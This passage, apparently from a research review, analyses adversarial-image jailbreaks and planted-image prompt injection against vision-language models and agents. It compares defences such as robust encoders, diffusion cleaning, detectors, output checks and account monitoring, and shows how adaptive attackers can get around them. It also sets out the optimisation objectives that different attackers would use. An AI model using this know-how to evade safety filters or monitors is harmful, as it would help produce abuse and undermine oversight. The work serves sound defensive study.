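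Malik and colleagues do not report how many outputs were toxic with an ordinary picture, so it is unclear how many of the 261 toxic outputs the adversarial image caused. It may be few, because 261 out of 1,200 is about 22 percent, and MiniGPT-4, which also uses Vicuna, gave toxic continuations to 29.1 percent of the same kind of prompts with an ordinary picture.

Even 128/255 is a bound, and the search probably didn't find the worst images within it. With ordinary CLIP, the attack produced the most toxic text under the tightest bound, although the looser bounds allow all the same images and more. The results show that one attack did less damage to the robust models, but they don't rule out images that would do more.

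Training the rest of the model cannot replace a robust encoder. When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, its average captioning score on clean pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the model still scored zero under a strong attack. Wang and colleagues reported a similar failure. Adding an undefended encoder next to a robust one also removed most of the protection. Under attacks limited to 8/255, a model with one robust encoder scored 75.6 for captions, but only 10.9 when ordinary CLIP was added, because the attacker could act through the weaker encoder.

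### Cleaning the picture first

Other defences change the picture before the model receives it. Qi and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds random noise and then uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures, to restore the image. The noisy version is

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · η

where η is random noise. When the noise weight √(1 − α) is 0.25, most of the picture remains. At 0.75 the weight of the picture, √α, is about 0.66, so the noise outweighs it. The noise is supposed to drown the adversarial pattern, and the diffusion model then fills in something that looks like an ordinary picture.

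The table shows the share of MiniGPT-4's continuations that Perspective rated as toxic after cleaning at each noise weight. The rate with an ordinary picture was 34.8 percent.

| Adversarial image | Not cleaned | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| No bound | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

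At every noise weight, cleaning reduced the toxicity rate for the unbounded image to slightly below the rate for an ordinary picture. It was less effective on the 16/255 image, which is surprising because noise should mask a fainter pattern more easily.

The diffusion model may explain the difference. A panda image altered by 16/255 still looks like a panda, so the restored picture can stay close to the attacked one. Coloured noise resembles no photograph, so the diffusion model has to generate most of the new picture, which leaves little of the attacker's pattern. Alternatively, a tight bound may force the search to find patterns with a strong effect for their size, and these may survive cleaning better.

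The data apparently come from one image per bound and are too limited to confirm either explanation. For the 16/255 image, a medium amount of noise worked much better than less or more. Qi and colleagues also did not report results for a cleaned version of the ordinary panda, and cleaning may itself have changed the panda in ways that affected the model's answers. Cleaning reduced identity attacks, the type of abuse closest to the 66 training sentences, from 8.4 percent of outputs to between 2.7 and 4.0 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for the ordinary picture. The attack's most specific effect had therefore largely disappeared, even where overall toxicity stayed near 50 percent.

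Bailey and colleagues tried two simpler defences on their fixed-message images, random noise and JPEG compression. Images made under looser bounds withstood the noise better, the opposite of the result with DiffPure. Both results can be right, because plain noise hides a strong pattern less completely than a weak one and, unlike DiffPure, does not redraw the picture. The attacks also had different aims, and Bailey and colleagues used only a small set of instructions because they had limited computing power.

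### Attackers who know about the defence

Neither group designed its images to survive the cleaning step. Qi and colleagues optimised theirs on MiniGPT-4 alone, and they warn that DiffPure may fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and searches for images that work despite it. Security researchers normally assume such an attacker because people eventually find out how a widely used defence works. A test with images made for the undefended model shows only that the defence stops existing attacks.

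The difference can be large. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the language-model defences they tested. Even a stronger version of the same kind of search can lower a defence's score. In Malik and colleagues' tests at 8/255, LLaVA with FARE had an average captioning score of 39.0 under a standard attack and 13.0 under a more thorough one.

A defence can also look strong because it makes the attacker's gradients useless, even though the harmful images still exist. Bailey and colleagues call this a common problem with defences that lack a certificate. Chameleon's conversion of images into tokens had a similar effect until Rando and colleagues worked around it.

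Malik and colleagues ran a partly adaptive test of added noise. Their attacker had the model's weights and knew that the system would add noise, but not the exact noise. The noise still raised LLaVA's scores from near zero to about the level of the robust models. But Malik and colleagues say this protection does not extend to attackers with full knowledge of the system.

Their explanation also gives a reason to doubt that the method would stop a noise image. Adding noise to an attacked photograph moved its features back towards those of the clean photograph. The similarity between the two sets of features rose from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 means they point in the same direction. A malicious user's noise image has no clean version for its features to return to. The attacks in the test also changed the image only within a small bound, and they aimed to cause wrong captions and answers, not toxic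 text.

### Detecting attacks

*Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, a 2026 survey, describes JailGuard, a method that detects attacks by changing the input. It makes several variants of a request, compares the model's responses and treats inconsistency as a sign of a jailbreak. This requires no limit on the change to the image, but it assumes that varying the input will disrupt the attack. An image that keeps working across the variants would produce consistent answers.

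Other detectors use signals from the model itself. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports results for LLaVA as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary input. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The paper's detector scored 1.0000 on Qi and colleagues' attack, compared with 0.7680 for an older method. On another attack the older method scored 0.0563, so it nearly always gave attacks lower suspicion scores than ordinary inputs.

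A perfect score on a published attack does not show how well the detector would catch images made to evade it. A provider also can't predict the number of false alarms from AUROC. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of ordinary requests, and that one request in 100,000 is an attack. A million requests would produce about 10 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. Blocking every flagged request would therefore mostly affect honest users. Third parties can also plant pictures designed to set off false alarms, as Shi and colleagues showed.

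### Defences that work whatever the picture looks like

Some defences do not depend on how far an image is from a photograph. One is to change the model's internal representations, the vectors its layers compute as it processes input and generates text. The developer trains the model so that representations that would have led to harmful text lead to a refusal or nonsense instead, while those for harmless text stay the same.

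This defence needs no limit on the change to the image, but it assumes that an adversarial image produces abuse through internal states similar to those covered in training. Images are a demanding test of that assumption because they can put the model into states that typed prompts do not reach. An attacker with the weights can also optimise a new image on the retrained model, so a fair test has to include images made this way.

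Any-Depth Alignment, which gives the model repeated chances to refuse while it is writing, could in principle interrupt a harmful answer whatever input caused it. But an image stays in the model's input and can keep affecting the model at each of these points.

Another defence keeps the image away from the model that writes or checks the answer. The survey describes one such method, Eyes Closed, Safety On, which converts the picture's content into text so that the model's ordinary refusals can work again. A noise image has little content to describe, and the conversion should remove most of the attacker's pattern. A model still has to process the picture to describe it, though, and Nie and colleagues have shown that altered pictures can make models describe things that aren't there.

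Checking the finished answer is simpler. Pixels cannot directly affect a separate model that reads only the text, so coloured noise is no harder to handle than an invisible edit. If the guard model also receives the image, the attacker can use pixels to attack it too.

The weakness of this check is its error rate. Eiras and colleagues found misses and false alarms in model judges, and these errors matter whether an image or a prompt produced the answer. Qi and colleagues warn that false alarms can introduce bias and make a model less helpful. The provider also has to pay to run another model and hold back all or part of an answer until the check finishes.

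Repeated attempts make a check's errors more serious, because the user may need only one harmful answer to get through. If a check misses 10 percent of harmful answers and its errors are independent, a user who gets the model to produce ten harmful answers has a 65 percent chance that at least one passes the check.

Repetition also gives the provider more evidence if it monitors accounts. In the same example, the check would flag nine of the ten answers on average, and the chance that it would flag none is one in ten billion. Monitoring accounts can therefore make an imperfect check much more useful, because the provider can restrict an account after several alarms, regardless of what the image looks like.

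The provider still has to allow for false alarms. If the check wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers, an honest user who receives 1,000 answers will set off about ten false alarms. Counting alarms alone would punish frequent users, so the provider has to consider what share of an account's answers the check flags and how serious the flagged answers are.

Monitoring works less well against someone who needs only a few attempts. A user who can prepare an image on a copy of the same model may hardly need to experiment on the service. Qi and colleagues also point out that people could share a single universal image online, which others could then use without technical knowledge. The provider might notice the same file arriving from many accounts, but each account would have a short record.

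### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Cleaning, detection, output checks and account monitoring all require the provider to run the model. Qi and colleagues stress that DiffPure and output filters cannot protect a model that attackers run themselves. Someone with the weights can leave out all of these defences, and no provider sees their requests.

Only defences in the weights remain, and these can make an attack harder, but they are not permanent. The user can train the model further, which may erode its refusals. FARE's encoder is designed to be interchangeable with ordinary CLIP so that developers can adopt it easily, but a user with the weights can also swap ordinary CLIP back in.

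A company that hosts a model built on open weights is in a better position, because it can keep its own changes private. Schlarmann and colleagues made adversarial images on OpenFlamingo, with changes limited to 4/255, and tried them on LLaVA. LLaVA's captioning score was 25.5 with the ordinary CLIP encoder, which the two models share, and at least 93.5 with any of the four robust encoders. Malik and colleagues likewise found that whether an attack transferred depended mostly on the encoder, even when the models shared a language model.

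These transfer tests measured wrong captions caused by small, bounded changes to images, so they don't show how well a private encoder would stop an unbounded jailbreak image. The protection also depends on which encoder the attacker can study. In Malik and colleagues' tests with changes limited to 8/255, adversarial images made for ordinary CLIP left the captioning score with FARE at 114.1, but those made for FARE reduced the score with ordinary CLIP to 44.9.

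## Malicious users and malicious third parties compared

When a provider finds abuse in one of its model's answers, the account holder may have asked for it, or a stranger's picture may have caused it. The model's failure can be identical in both cases, but the people involved have different aims, and those aims affect which images the attacker can use and who can help.

| | Malicious user | Malicious third party |
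|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | The people the output is about or is used against | Usually the honest user |
| Who must not notice | No person, though a hosted service may run automatic checks | The honest user, unless a program collects the picture |
| Who chooses the starting image | The user, who may start from noise | The third party, who needs a picture that people or programs will give to a model |
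| Who writes the text prompt | The user | The honest user, or an agent working for them |
| How many tries and how much feedback | As many tries as the provider allows, with every answer visible | Unlimited rehearsal on a copy of the model, then usually no feedback after publication |
| What counts as success | A usable harmful answer from any attempt | The planted effect, after a prompt that somebody else wrote |
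| Who can intervene | The provider if it runs the model, and nobody if the user does | The honest user, the provider, the application's designer and the site that hosts the picture |

An image that rarely works can still be useful to either attacker. Suppose an image succeeds 5 percent of the time and attempts are independent. A user who tries 14 times has about an even chance of at least one success. A third party can't retry but may reach many people. If a million people see a planted picture and one in 1,000 shows it to the right model, the attack succeeds in about 50 of those 1,000 conversations. Unlike a malicious user, a third party depends on someone else to show the image to the model. Most published success rates for planted images leave out this step because the tests start with the image already in the model's input.

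A malicious third party's output often has to meet a higher standard than a malicious user's. Bailey and colleagues required their fixed message to appear exactly, because a garbled web address is useless and odd wording might make the user suspicious. *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Texts* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack by Fu and colleagues in which an image made a model call a software tool of the attacker's choice. Human judges then assessed whether the visible reply still seemed natural and helpful. A malicious user doesn't need the reply to look innocent, and can ignore an apology at the start or a stray sentence at the end.

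The last row of the table also depends on whether the user is the attacker. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) suggests monitoring activity, verifying identities and banning accounts to counter attacks by users. Its suggestions for planted inputs include filtering instructions out of outside material and educating users, who in this case have a reason to cooperate.

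Cooperation also matters when people run the model themselves, because a malicious user will leave out any filter, while an honest user has good reason to clean incoming images and check the model's answers.

### Which attacker goes with which bound

The main studies of 2023 include both malicious users and malicious third parties, each with unbounded and tightly bounded images, although one might expect unbounded images only from users and tightly bounded ones only from third parties.

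| | Unbounded | Bounded |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Carlini and colleagues; Qi and colleagues, starting from noise; Bailey and colleagues, jailbreak | Qi and colleagues, starting from a panda; Bailey and colleagues, jailbreak |
| Malicious third party | Bagdasaryan and colleagues; Bailey and colleagues, fixed message, leaked context and disinformation | Schlarmann and Hein; Bailey and colleagues, the same three aims |

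The placement of Carlini and colleagues is debatable, since they mainly wanted to measure a model's worst behaviour, whoever caused it. They fit best with the malicious user because their images looked like noise. Moving them would leave no cell empty, because Bailey and colleagues appear in all four.

The size of a bound doesn't show whether the attacker is a user or a third party. Qi and colleagues' tightest bound for a malicious user was 16/255, and Shi and colleagues later used the same value by default for pictures planted by a third party.

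A realistic limit on changes to the picture depends on who the attacker is, how much of the picture they control, and who or what will inspect it. A third party has good reason to keep the changes small if a person will see the picture, but not if only a program will. Bailey and colleagues' patches, which limit the area of the change, don't fit either column.

### The same abusive sentence from two attackers

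A malicious user and a malicious third party can both want a model to produce the same sentence y, such as one that insults the followers of a religion. The user wants the model to write y, while the third party posts a picture online so that a follower of that religion will read y in a model's answer.

A malicious user may submit noise, but a malicious third party needs an image that people will save and ask the model about, such as a photograph of an unusual temple. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, the user's inputs are unconstrained, while the third party's must be non-suspicious. A study might represent the third party by limiting changes to a photograph to a bound of 8/255, but this allows far fewer images than a third party could actually use.

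The two attackers also need different things from the search. Let c be the text that accompanies image x. The user can settle on one request, c*, and look for an image that makes this loss small:

−log p(y | x, c*)

A malicious third party has to keep the average loss, −log p(y | x, c), low over everything an honest user might type. Suppose honest users ask one of four questions equally often. Image A gives y a probability of 0.9 after the first question and 0.1 after each of the others. Image B gives it 0.5 after all four. A malicious user can type the first question and should choose A, which has a loss of 0.11 there, against 0.69 for B. The third party should choose B, whose average loss is 0.69, against 1.75 for A. Image B would produce y in half of the conversations with honest users, and image A in 30 percent.

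The two attacks also need different measures of success. A malicious user who already has the target sentence y gains little when a model repeats it, and more likely wants abuse on demand, about other people and in other forms. Since y only stands in for that abuse, a good test counts how often the model carries out new requests. A malicious third party wants the model to output y itself, so a good test of that attack counts how often y appears after ordinary questions.

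An insult also differs from other planted messages because the reader will recognise it immediately. A false stock tip has to pass as honest advice, but an insult only requires that the altered picture go unnoticed until the answer appears. The reader may then blame the model, since nothing visible in the picture explains the insult. Schlarmann and Hein warn that attackers could spread toxic content that seems to come from the model itself. If the stranger wants to discredit the service, this misplaced blame helps them do so.

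Defences that try to recover the model's normal reading of a picture suit the stranger's photograph better than the user's noise, but checking the finished answer works equally well for both. Deciding what to do after the check flags an answer is difficult, because suspending the account would stop a malicious user but punish the stranger's victim. NIST suggests acting against users whose intentions appear malicious, which requires the provider to infer intentions from its records. The prompt is a useful clue, since someone who asked about a temple probably did not want an insult. It isn't conclusive, because Carlini and colleagues forced toxic words after harmless conversations, so a malicious user could type an innocent question too. Repeated attempts with slightly different images would be harder to explain innocently.

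### What limits a malicious user

A malicious user who runs the model on their own computer has almost no constraints. The image must still have valid pixel values, and the user needs enough computing power and some skill to make it, or an image made by someone who has both.

A hosted service takes away some of this control before it checks any image. According to NIST, providers can limit the number of queries, fix settings such as the temperature, and withhold token probabilities. Fewer queries and less information from each make it harder for the user to improve an image on the service itself.

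Even when an image doesn't have to fool a person, it may have to get past an automatic check. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes two such attacks and classes the attacker as a user in both. Dong and colleagues targeted the face detection and toxicity detection in Bard, Google's chatbot in 2023. Gong and colleagues wrote harmful requests inside pictures in a form meant to escape GPT-4V's text detector.

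If D is the program's verdict on an image, the user's permitted set becomes

all x with 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 255 for every i, and D(x) = pass

This set is quite different from a small region around a photograph. It contains any bizarre picture that the program wrongly accepts, so an attack that looks absurd to people may pass the check. It may also exclude a perturbation too faint for people to see, if the program is sensitive to it.

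An automatic check can inspect every upload, which people could not do on a large service. But it may give the attacker feedback. If the service rejects a user's image, the user learns that the attempt failed and can try another, whereas a third party seldom finds out why a stranger ignored a picture. NIST warns that detectors can be attacked too and may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. It also cites Tramèr's result that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, which is still very difficult.

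A check for noise could give a malicious user a practical reason to accept a bound. The user could submit a slightly altered photograph instead of noise, and the attack need not be weaker. In Bailey and colleagues' tests, the jailbreak image made within a bound of 8/255 worked more often than the unbounded one. The check would stop the crudest images but might do little to hinder a capable attacker.

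So the claim that a malicious user faces no constraint holds for private copies, and only for how the image looks. On a hosted service, the provider's programs can screen images in place of a human viewer, and the user has to find out what those programs will accept.

### When the roles overlap

Qi and colleagues expect that an expert can make a jailbreak image that people without technical knowledge then use. The image can be noise, but it must work across many requests because the expert doesn't know what each person will ask, a problem that third parties normally have. Unlike someone who plants an image for strangers, the expert may get reports from the people who try it.

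NIST describes a similar attack on training data. An attacker inserts examples that teach the model to respond to a certain phrase. The phrase later works as a universal jailbreak for anyone who types it, including people who have never met the attacker.

People who use a shared jailbreak image also take a risk, because its maker could try to optimise it to leak the user's text as well as to defeat refusals. Bailey and colleagues achieved each effect separately but did not test an image that does both. If such an image worked, the person using it would be both a malicious user and the victim of a malicious third party.

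Carlini and colleagues mention a different overlap, in which an honest user copies malicious data from an attacker, for example by saving a picture from a website and uploading it to a chatbot. This can defeat protections that depend on where an input came from. The defences NIST lists include training models to trust some sources more than others and marking outside data as untrusted. An assistant that fetches the picture from the website can apply the rules for outside data, but if the user uploads it, a simple version of these defences would treat it as the user's own input and trust it more. The service would have to treat every uploaded image as potentially hostile, even from users it trusts.

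When an agent reads images for its user, it may process a picture that no person sees, but its behaviour may still have to look normal. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, Fu and colleagues' search balanced three goals: keeping the image inconspicuous, keeping the reply useful and triggering the chosen tool. If nobody will see the image, an attacker could drop the first goal and concentrate on the other two.

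Agents can also pass harmful images to one another. *SoK* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of threats to multimodal systems, describes a simulation by Gu and colleagues with up to one million agents built on LLaVA-1.5. One adversarial image in a single agent's memory started a jailbreak that spread to the others. An agent later in the chain receives the attack from another compromised agent, whose user may be honest. Blocking that user's account might slow the spread, but it would not block the person who made the image.

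For agents, it may be more effective to restrict what they can do than to try to recognise every bad image. NIST suggests dividing work among models with different permissions and letting them handle untrusted data only through well-defined interfaces. Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a formula from communications engineering:

C = B · log₂(1 + S/N)

In the original formula, C is the capacity of a channel, B its bandwidth, S the strength of the signal and N the strength of the noise. Capacity changes in proportion to B but only logarithmically with S/N. If S/N is 15, halving B halves the capacity, while halving S/N lowers it by only about 23 percent. Sun and colleagues compare bandwidth with the actions and data flows that a system permits, and argue that limiting these constrains an attacker more firmly than improving the model's handling of signal and noise. The formula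 is an analogy here, so these percentages don't predict how much harm a real restriction would prevent. The practical advice is sound without the formula, since an agent without permission to send email can't email the user's data to an attacker, whatever the image contains.

### How official and survey taxonomies draw the line

In NIST's terms, the attacker in a direct prompting attack is the system's primary user, who sends queries to it. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who changes something the model will read, such as a document or web page, and the primary user is often the victim. A user who submits a jailbreak image is therefore making a direct attack, while someone who plants an image on a web page for an agent to read is making an indirect one.

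A picture that an honest user copies and uploads is harder to classify. The attacker is a third party, as in indirect injection, but the picture arrives in the user's own query. NIST explains indirect injection mainly in terms of outside resources that a system takes in while it runs. It still seems best to classify the picture as indirect, because the user is the victim, not the attacker.

NIST also classifies attacks by their aim, so the category of the abusive sentence in the earlier example depends on who causes it. If a user gets around the owner's restrictions to obtain it, the attack is "misuse enablement". If a stranger plants it, the best fit is an integrity violation, in which the attacker makes the system work against its intended purpose. Shi and colleagues' pictures, which cause a service to refuse innocent requests, would count as an attack on availability. NIST's section on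 indirect injection lists availability, integrity and privacy as possible targets, but not misuse.

An earlier edition of the taxonomy seems to have focused more on the output. According to SC Media's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats*, it had a category called "abuse" that covered malicious content, including hate speech, which attackers could produce through direct or indirect injection. The sentence would therefore count as abuse whether a user requested it or a stranger planted it. The 2025 categories are more helpful to a provider deciding whom to protect, but they make it less obvious that both attacks produce the same text.

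The word "jailbreak" is still ambiguous. NIST defines it as a direct prompting attack, in which a user wants forbidden output. But NIST also lists jailbreaking among the techniques for indirect injection, where it means overriding the developer's instructions, which a third party can also do.

The main table in the survey by Liu and colleagues lists 14 studies and labels the attacker as a user in ten, a third party in three and both in one, by Bailey and colleagues. These labels don't always follow from the experiments. Luo and colleagues made OpenFlamingo produce text chosen in advance, and so did Schlarmann and Hein, but the table lists a malicious user for the first study and a third party for the second. Luo and colleagues wanted their images to keep working when the prompt changed, which is at least as useful to a third party who can't control the prompt as it is to a user.

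Liu and colleagues also define an adversarial image as a clean picture with changes that people can hardly perceive. This definition fits Schlarmann and Hein's photographs but not the unbounded images that Carlini and colleagues and Qi and colleagues started from noise, although the table includes both studies. It requires every adversarial image to be inconspicuous, when only some attackers need that.

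Sun and colleagues instead organise their survey by the flow of information that an attack disrupts. They separate 42 attacks on models from 31 on larger systems, such as groups of agents. The survey classes Bagdasaryan and colleagues' planted images as jailbreaks, along with the images of Carlini and colleagues and Qi and colleagues, because all of them use added noise to disturb the model's predictions. This grouping reflects the shared mechanism well, but a provider that finds abuse in an answer also needs to know whether the account holder wanted it. NIST's distinction between the primary user and a third party is more useful for that.

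## What an adversarial image adds to a user's other means

A malicious user who holds a model's weights can change the weights instead of making an adversarial image. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can remove a model's refusals, and the model will then answer typed requests without an image. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar conclude in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* that alignment is "pointless" against people who can write code or have a small budget. Such people can pay someone to fine-tune an open model, or download one that somebody else has already changed. If so, the malicious user in the 2023 experiments could get such text more easily by these other means.

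### Cheaper ways to get the same text

Models without refusals are easy to find. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, between January 2024 and March 2026. Other people had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. A language model sorted the entries and nobody checked the results, so the counts are approximate, but thousands would remain even if half the entries were wrong.

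Removing refusals also takes less skill than it used to. Until November 2025, it required knowing how a model works internally. A free program then reduced it to one command, and the number of new models without refusals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. 10a Labs cites an earlier survey by Sokhansanj, which found that such models complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests.

A user can sometimes get harmful output from a weakly aligned model just by asking for it. In Qi and colleagues' test, MiniGPT-4 complied with 20 to 50 percent of harmful instructions, depending on the category, when given an ordinary image. Repeating a request improves the chance of success unless the model always refuses it. If each attempt independently has a 20 percent chance of success, ten attempts give an 89 percent chance of at least one success. LLaVA complied only 4 percent of the time in Bailey and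 colleagues' test, which would give a 34 percent chance over ten attempts under the same assumption.

| Means | Access needed | Skill | Main cost | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making an adversarial image | The model's weights | Some machine learning | A long search for each model | Compliance rose from 4% to 92% on LLaVA (Bailey and colleagues) |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a service that offers fine-tuning | Some, though less since late 2025 | A short training run | One seller reports 2.2% refusals after fine-tuning and other changes |
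| Downloading a model without refusals | A computer that can run it | Little | The computer | 74.1% compliance (Sokhansanj) |
| Typing the request | Any access to the model | None | Repeated attempts | 4% on LLaVA, 20–50% on MiniGPT-4 |

The percentages come from different models, requests and judges, so they don't show that using an adversarial image works better than using a model without refusals. Qi and colleagues also didn't show that images work better than ordinary prompts, because their text attack was an optimised string of tokens, not a prompt that a person would write.

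For someone who only wants abusive text, a text-only model without refusals is simpler and will do just as well. The adversarial image adds nothing to the content of the answer. An exception is a user who wants a model to mock a particular photograph, which requires a model that accepts images. Even then, the user could look for a vision-language model without refusals.

### Sharing the image, and using it on someone else's computer

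One reply to this objection is that people without technical knowledge can use a universal image that an expert has made. This reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because people can also share a model that doesn't refuse requests. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use or recommend such models. Of these, 110 mention a connection to the messaging service Telegram, where people can chat with a model without installing it.

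A shared image still has one advantage because it can work on a model that someone else is running. Qi and colleagues note that many online services use open models because training a large model is expensive. An attacker can download the same model, use it to make an image, and upload the image to the service. Fine-tuning wouldn't work here because the attacker can't change the service's copy of the model.

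*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) examined 320,102 language-model services that anyone could reach over the internet. That number doesn't measure how many are open to this attack, which also requires a service to accept images, run the model the image was made for and lack a filter that catches the result.

A user might make an adversarial image to exploit a model that is too large for a home computer or is connected to useful data or tools. These advantages matter more for fraud and computer crime than for insults, which a small model can write. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, found that OpenAI's older Davinci models wrote malicious code and phishing messages better than two open models without refusals. More recently, Google described illicit services that claimed to have their own models but relied on jailbroken commercial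 ones. So some criminals still want what commercial models offer, despite the supply of open alternatives, and an image would be most useful to them against those commercial models. But those models are mostly closed, and images made on other models have rarely been shown to make closed models comply.

Narayanan and colleagues also consider casual users, such as a teenager who wants to bully a classmate. These people use finished products and won't install and modify a model. Alignment stops many of them, and a shared adversarial image could help them get past it. But a company that runs a product can search for known attack strings, and could look for copies of a known image in the same way.

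### A test that does not need a criminal

The experiments can be worth doing even if no malicious user ever copies them. Carlini and colleagues wanted to measure worst-case behavior, and they point to the testing of neural networks in high-stakes uses. Nobody can yet prove that such a network is safe, but each adversarial example researchers find sets a lower bound on its worst error.

Fine-tuning can't replace this test. A fine-tuned model that writes abuse has different weights from the model its developer released, so its behaviour shows only that someone can make a safe model unsafe. An adversarial image leaves the weights unchanged and exposes a failure in the released model. That failure also matters for planted images, because a third party usually can't alter the victim's model or persuade the victim to switch to another, and so can't use the easier means in the table.

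Carlini and colleagues add a longer-term reason. Some alignment researchers believe that very advanced models will have to be aligned to avoid a threat to humanity's survival. If they are right, even one input that breaks such a model's alignment could be disastrous. Narayanan and colleagues answer that well-resourced people will deliberately misuse AI before any model becomes dangerous by itself, and that society has to prepare for them whether or not alignment works. Their answer affects how much to rely on alignment, but knowing when alignment fails remains just as useful.

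A worst-case test has an obvious limit, however. It can't show how often anyone will use the input it finds.

### What the misuse reports record

Companies that run large models publish reports of the misuse they detect. Their reports from 2025 and 2026 describe plenty of misuse through typed requests, and none of the cases below involves an optimised image.

According to TechTarget, Google's researchers said in January 2025 that attackers had tried basic, publicly available jailbreak prompts on Gemini without success. The researchers had seen no "original or persistent" prompt attacks or other attacks on machine learning. As of February 2026, Google had still not observed direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threats (skilled, usually state-backed hacking groups), but it had seen frequent attempts by private organisations to copy its models (Google, 2026).

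OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) comes closest to the subject, because some of the users wanted abusive text. One group of accounts asked ChatGPT for short comments insulting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, and ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks. Another group produced large batches of comments, some repeating antisemitic tropes. Both groups typed their requests. They also had ChatGPT make or edit pictures for social media, but the report mentions no images designed to get past a refusal.

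A user who meets a refusal may look for help elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same person asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The person's other reports mentioned Chinese open models running on local computers. This fits Narayanan and colleagues' objection well, although OpenAI does not say that a local model did the work ChatGPT had refused.

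Earlier misuse followed the same pattern. Google DeepMind (2024) and two partners studied nearly 200 media reports of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024. In most cases, people exploited what the systems could already do rather than attacking the models, according to The Decoder's *AI-powered opinion manipulation emerges as the biggest threat of generative models*.

### What the reports could miss

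Company reports are a poor place to look for evidence of this attack. Making the image requires the model's weights, and the image is easiest to use on a private copy of the same model, where no company keeps records. The companies that publish the most detailed reports mainly run closed models, on which such images are least likely to work.

The reports also include only what a company has noticed. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, all found by its own filters or investigators. An image that got past the filters and produced nothing suspicious would not appear in such data. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that offenders increasingly used several companies' models, so each company may see only part of an operation.

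Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. Someone privately coaxing insults out of a chatbot would be unlikely to qualify, but a working adversarial image probably would, because it would be new. The lack of published cases is therefore some evidence that such images are not being used on the large closed services.

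Finding no cases in the reports is much weaker evidence about open models. Suppose someone starts with a 50 percent estimate that criminals use these images on closed services, and the same estimate for private copies of open models. If use on closed services had an 80 percent chance of appearing in the reports, finding no cases should lower the first estimate to about 17 percent. If use on private copies had only a 10 percent chance of appearing, the second estimate should fall only to about 47 percent. The 80 and 10 percent are invented, but the chance of detection surely differs a great deal between the two settings.

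### Who reads the abuse

Carlini and colleagues call the harms they demonstrated "fairly benign", partly because anyone can find similar abuse online. It is hard to identify a victim when the only person who reads an insult is the one who asked for it. Narayanan and colleagues think it silly to blame a developer when a chatbot insults a user who has tricked it into doing so.

A few kinds of content are harmful whatever anyone does with them. *AI safety is not a model property* gives the example of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but treats such cases as exceptions to the rule that the harm of misuse depends on more than the model. Most toxic text seems to follow the rule. It can still do harm when only the user reads it, for example if someone in distress asks for encouragement to hurt themselves.

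The same sentence does more harm when the user sends it to the person it targets. Narayanan and colleagues imagine a teenager who generates dozens of hostile messages that seem to come from different people. A language model makes this easier because it can vary the wording and write as many messages as the teenager wants.

Volume is less important when the aim is to influence the public. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes an operation linked to Russia that used one prompt to generate seven posts for the social network X. Investigators found six of them online. The most viewed, with over 150,000 views, came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least viewed, with 57, came from an account with 827. A post's reach therefore probably depended mainly on who posted it. The campaigns in OpenAI's June report attracted little attention.

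Another source of propaganda text adds little if nobody reads it. But a harasser needs only one reader, the victim, and each additional message can add to the distress. If an adversarial image ever made toxic text more harmful, it would more likely do so in targeted harassment on a hosted service than in mass persuasion. Even then, the harasser could instead use a model without refusals or write the messages by hand.

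### From insults to dangerous instructions

Carlini and colleagues mention dangerous instructions and leaked training data as other possible targets. Choosing toxic words, which a program can check for, made large experiments cheap, but it also removed a difficulty that matters for more serious misuse. Any fluent model knows how to insult people, so the only obstacle is its refusal. Dangerous instructions also have to be right:

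chance of a useful answer = chance that the model complies × chance that a compliant answer is correct and complete

Suppose an image makes a model comply 90 percent of the time. If 2 percent of its compliant answers would work, the user gets a working answer 1.8 percent of the time. With a more capable model that complies just as often but whose answers work 60 percent of the time, the user gets one 54 percent of the time, which is 30 times as often.

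The 2023 results are almost entirely about whether the model complies. Qi and colleagues and Bailey and colleagues both found increased compliance with explicit harmful requests, which is fair evidence that the method isn't limited to producing rude words. Neither study measured whether the dangerous answers would have worked.

Carlini and colleagues say that their attacks apply directly to other bad behaviour in larger and more capable systems. The mathematics does carry over, since an attacker with the weights can replace a toxic target with any other text. But the search may not succeed as easily, because the models they tested were small and newer ones may have had more safety training, including training on images. An image that pushes a model into an unusual state might also worsen its reasoning, which would hardly affect an insult but could ruin a long set of instructions.

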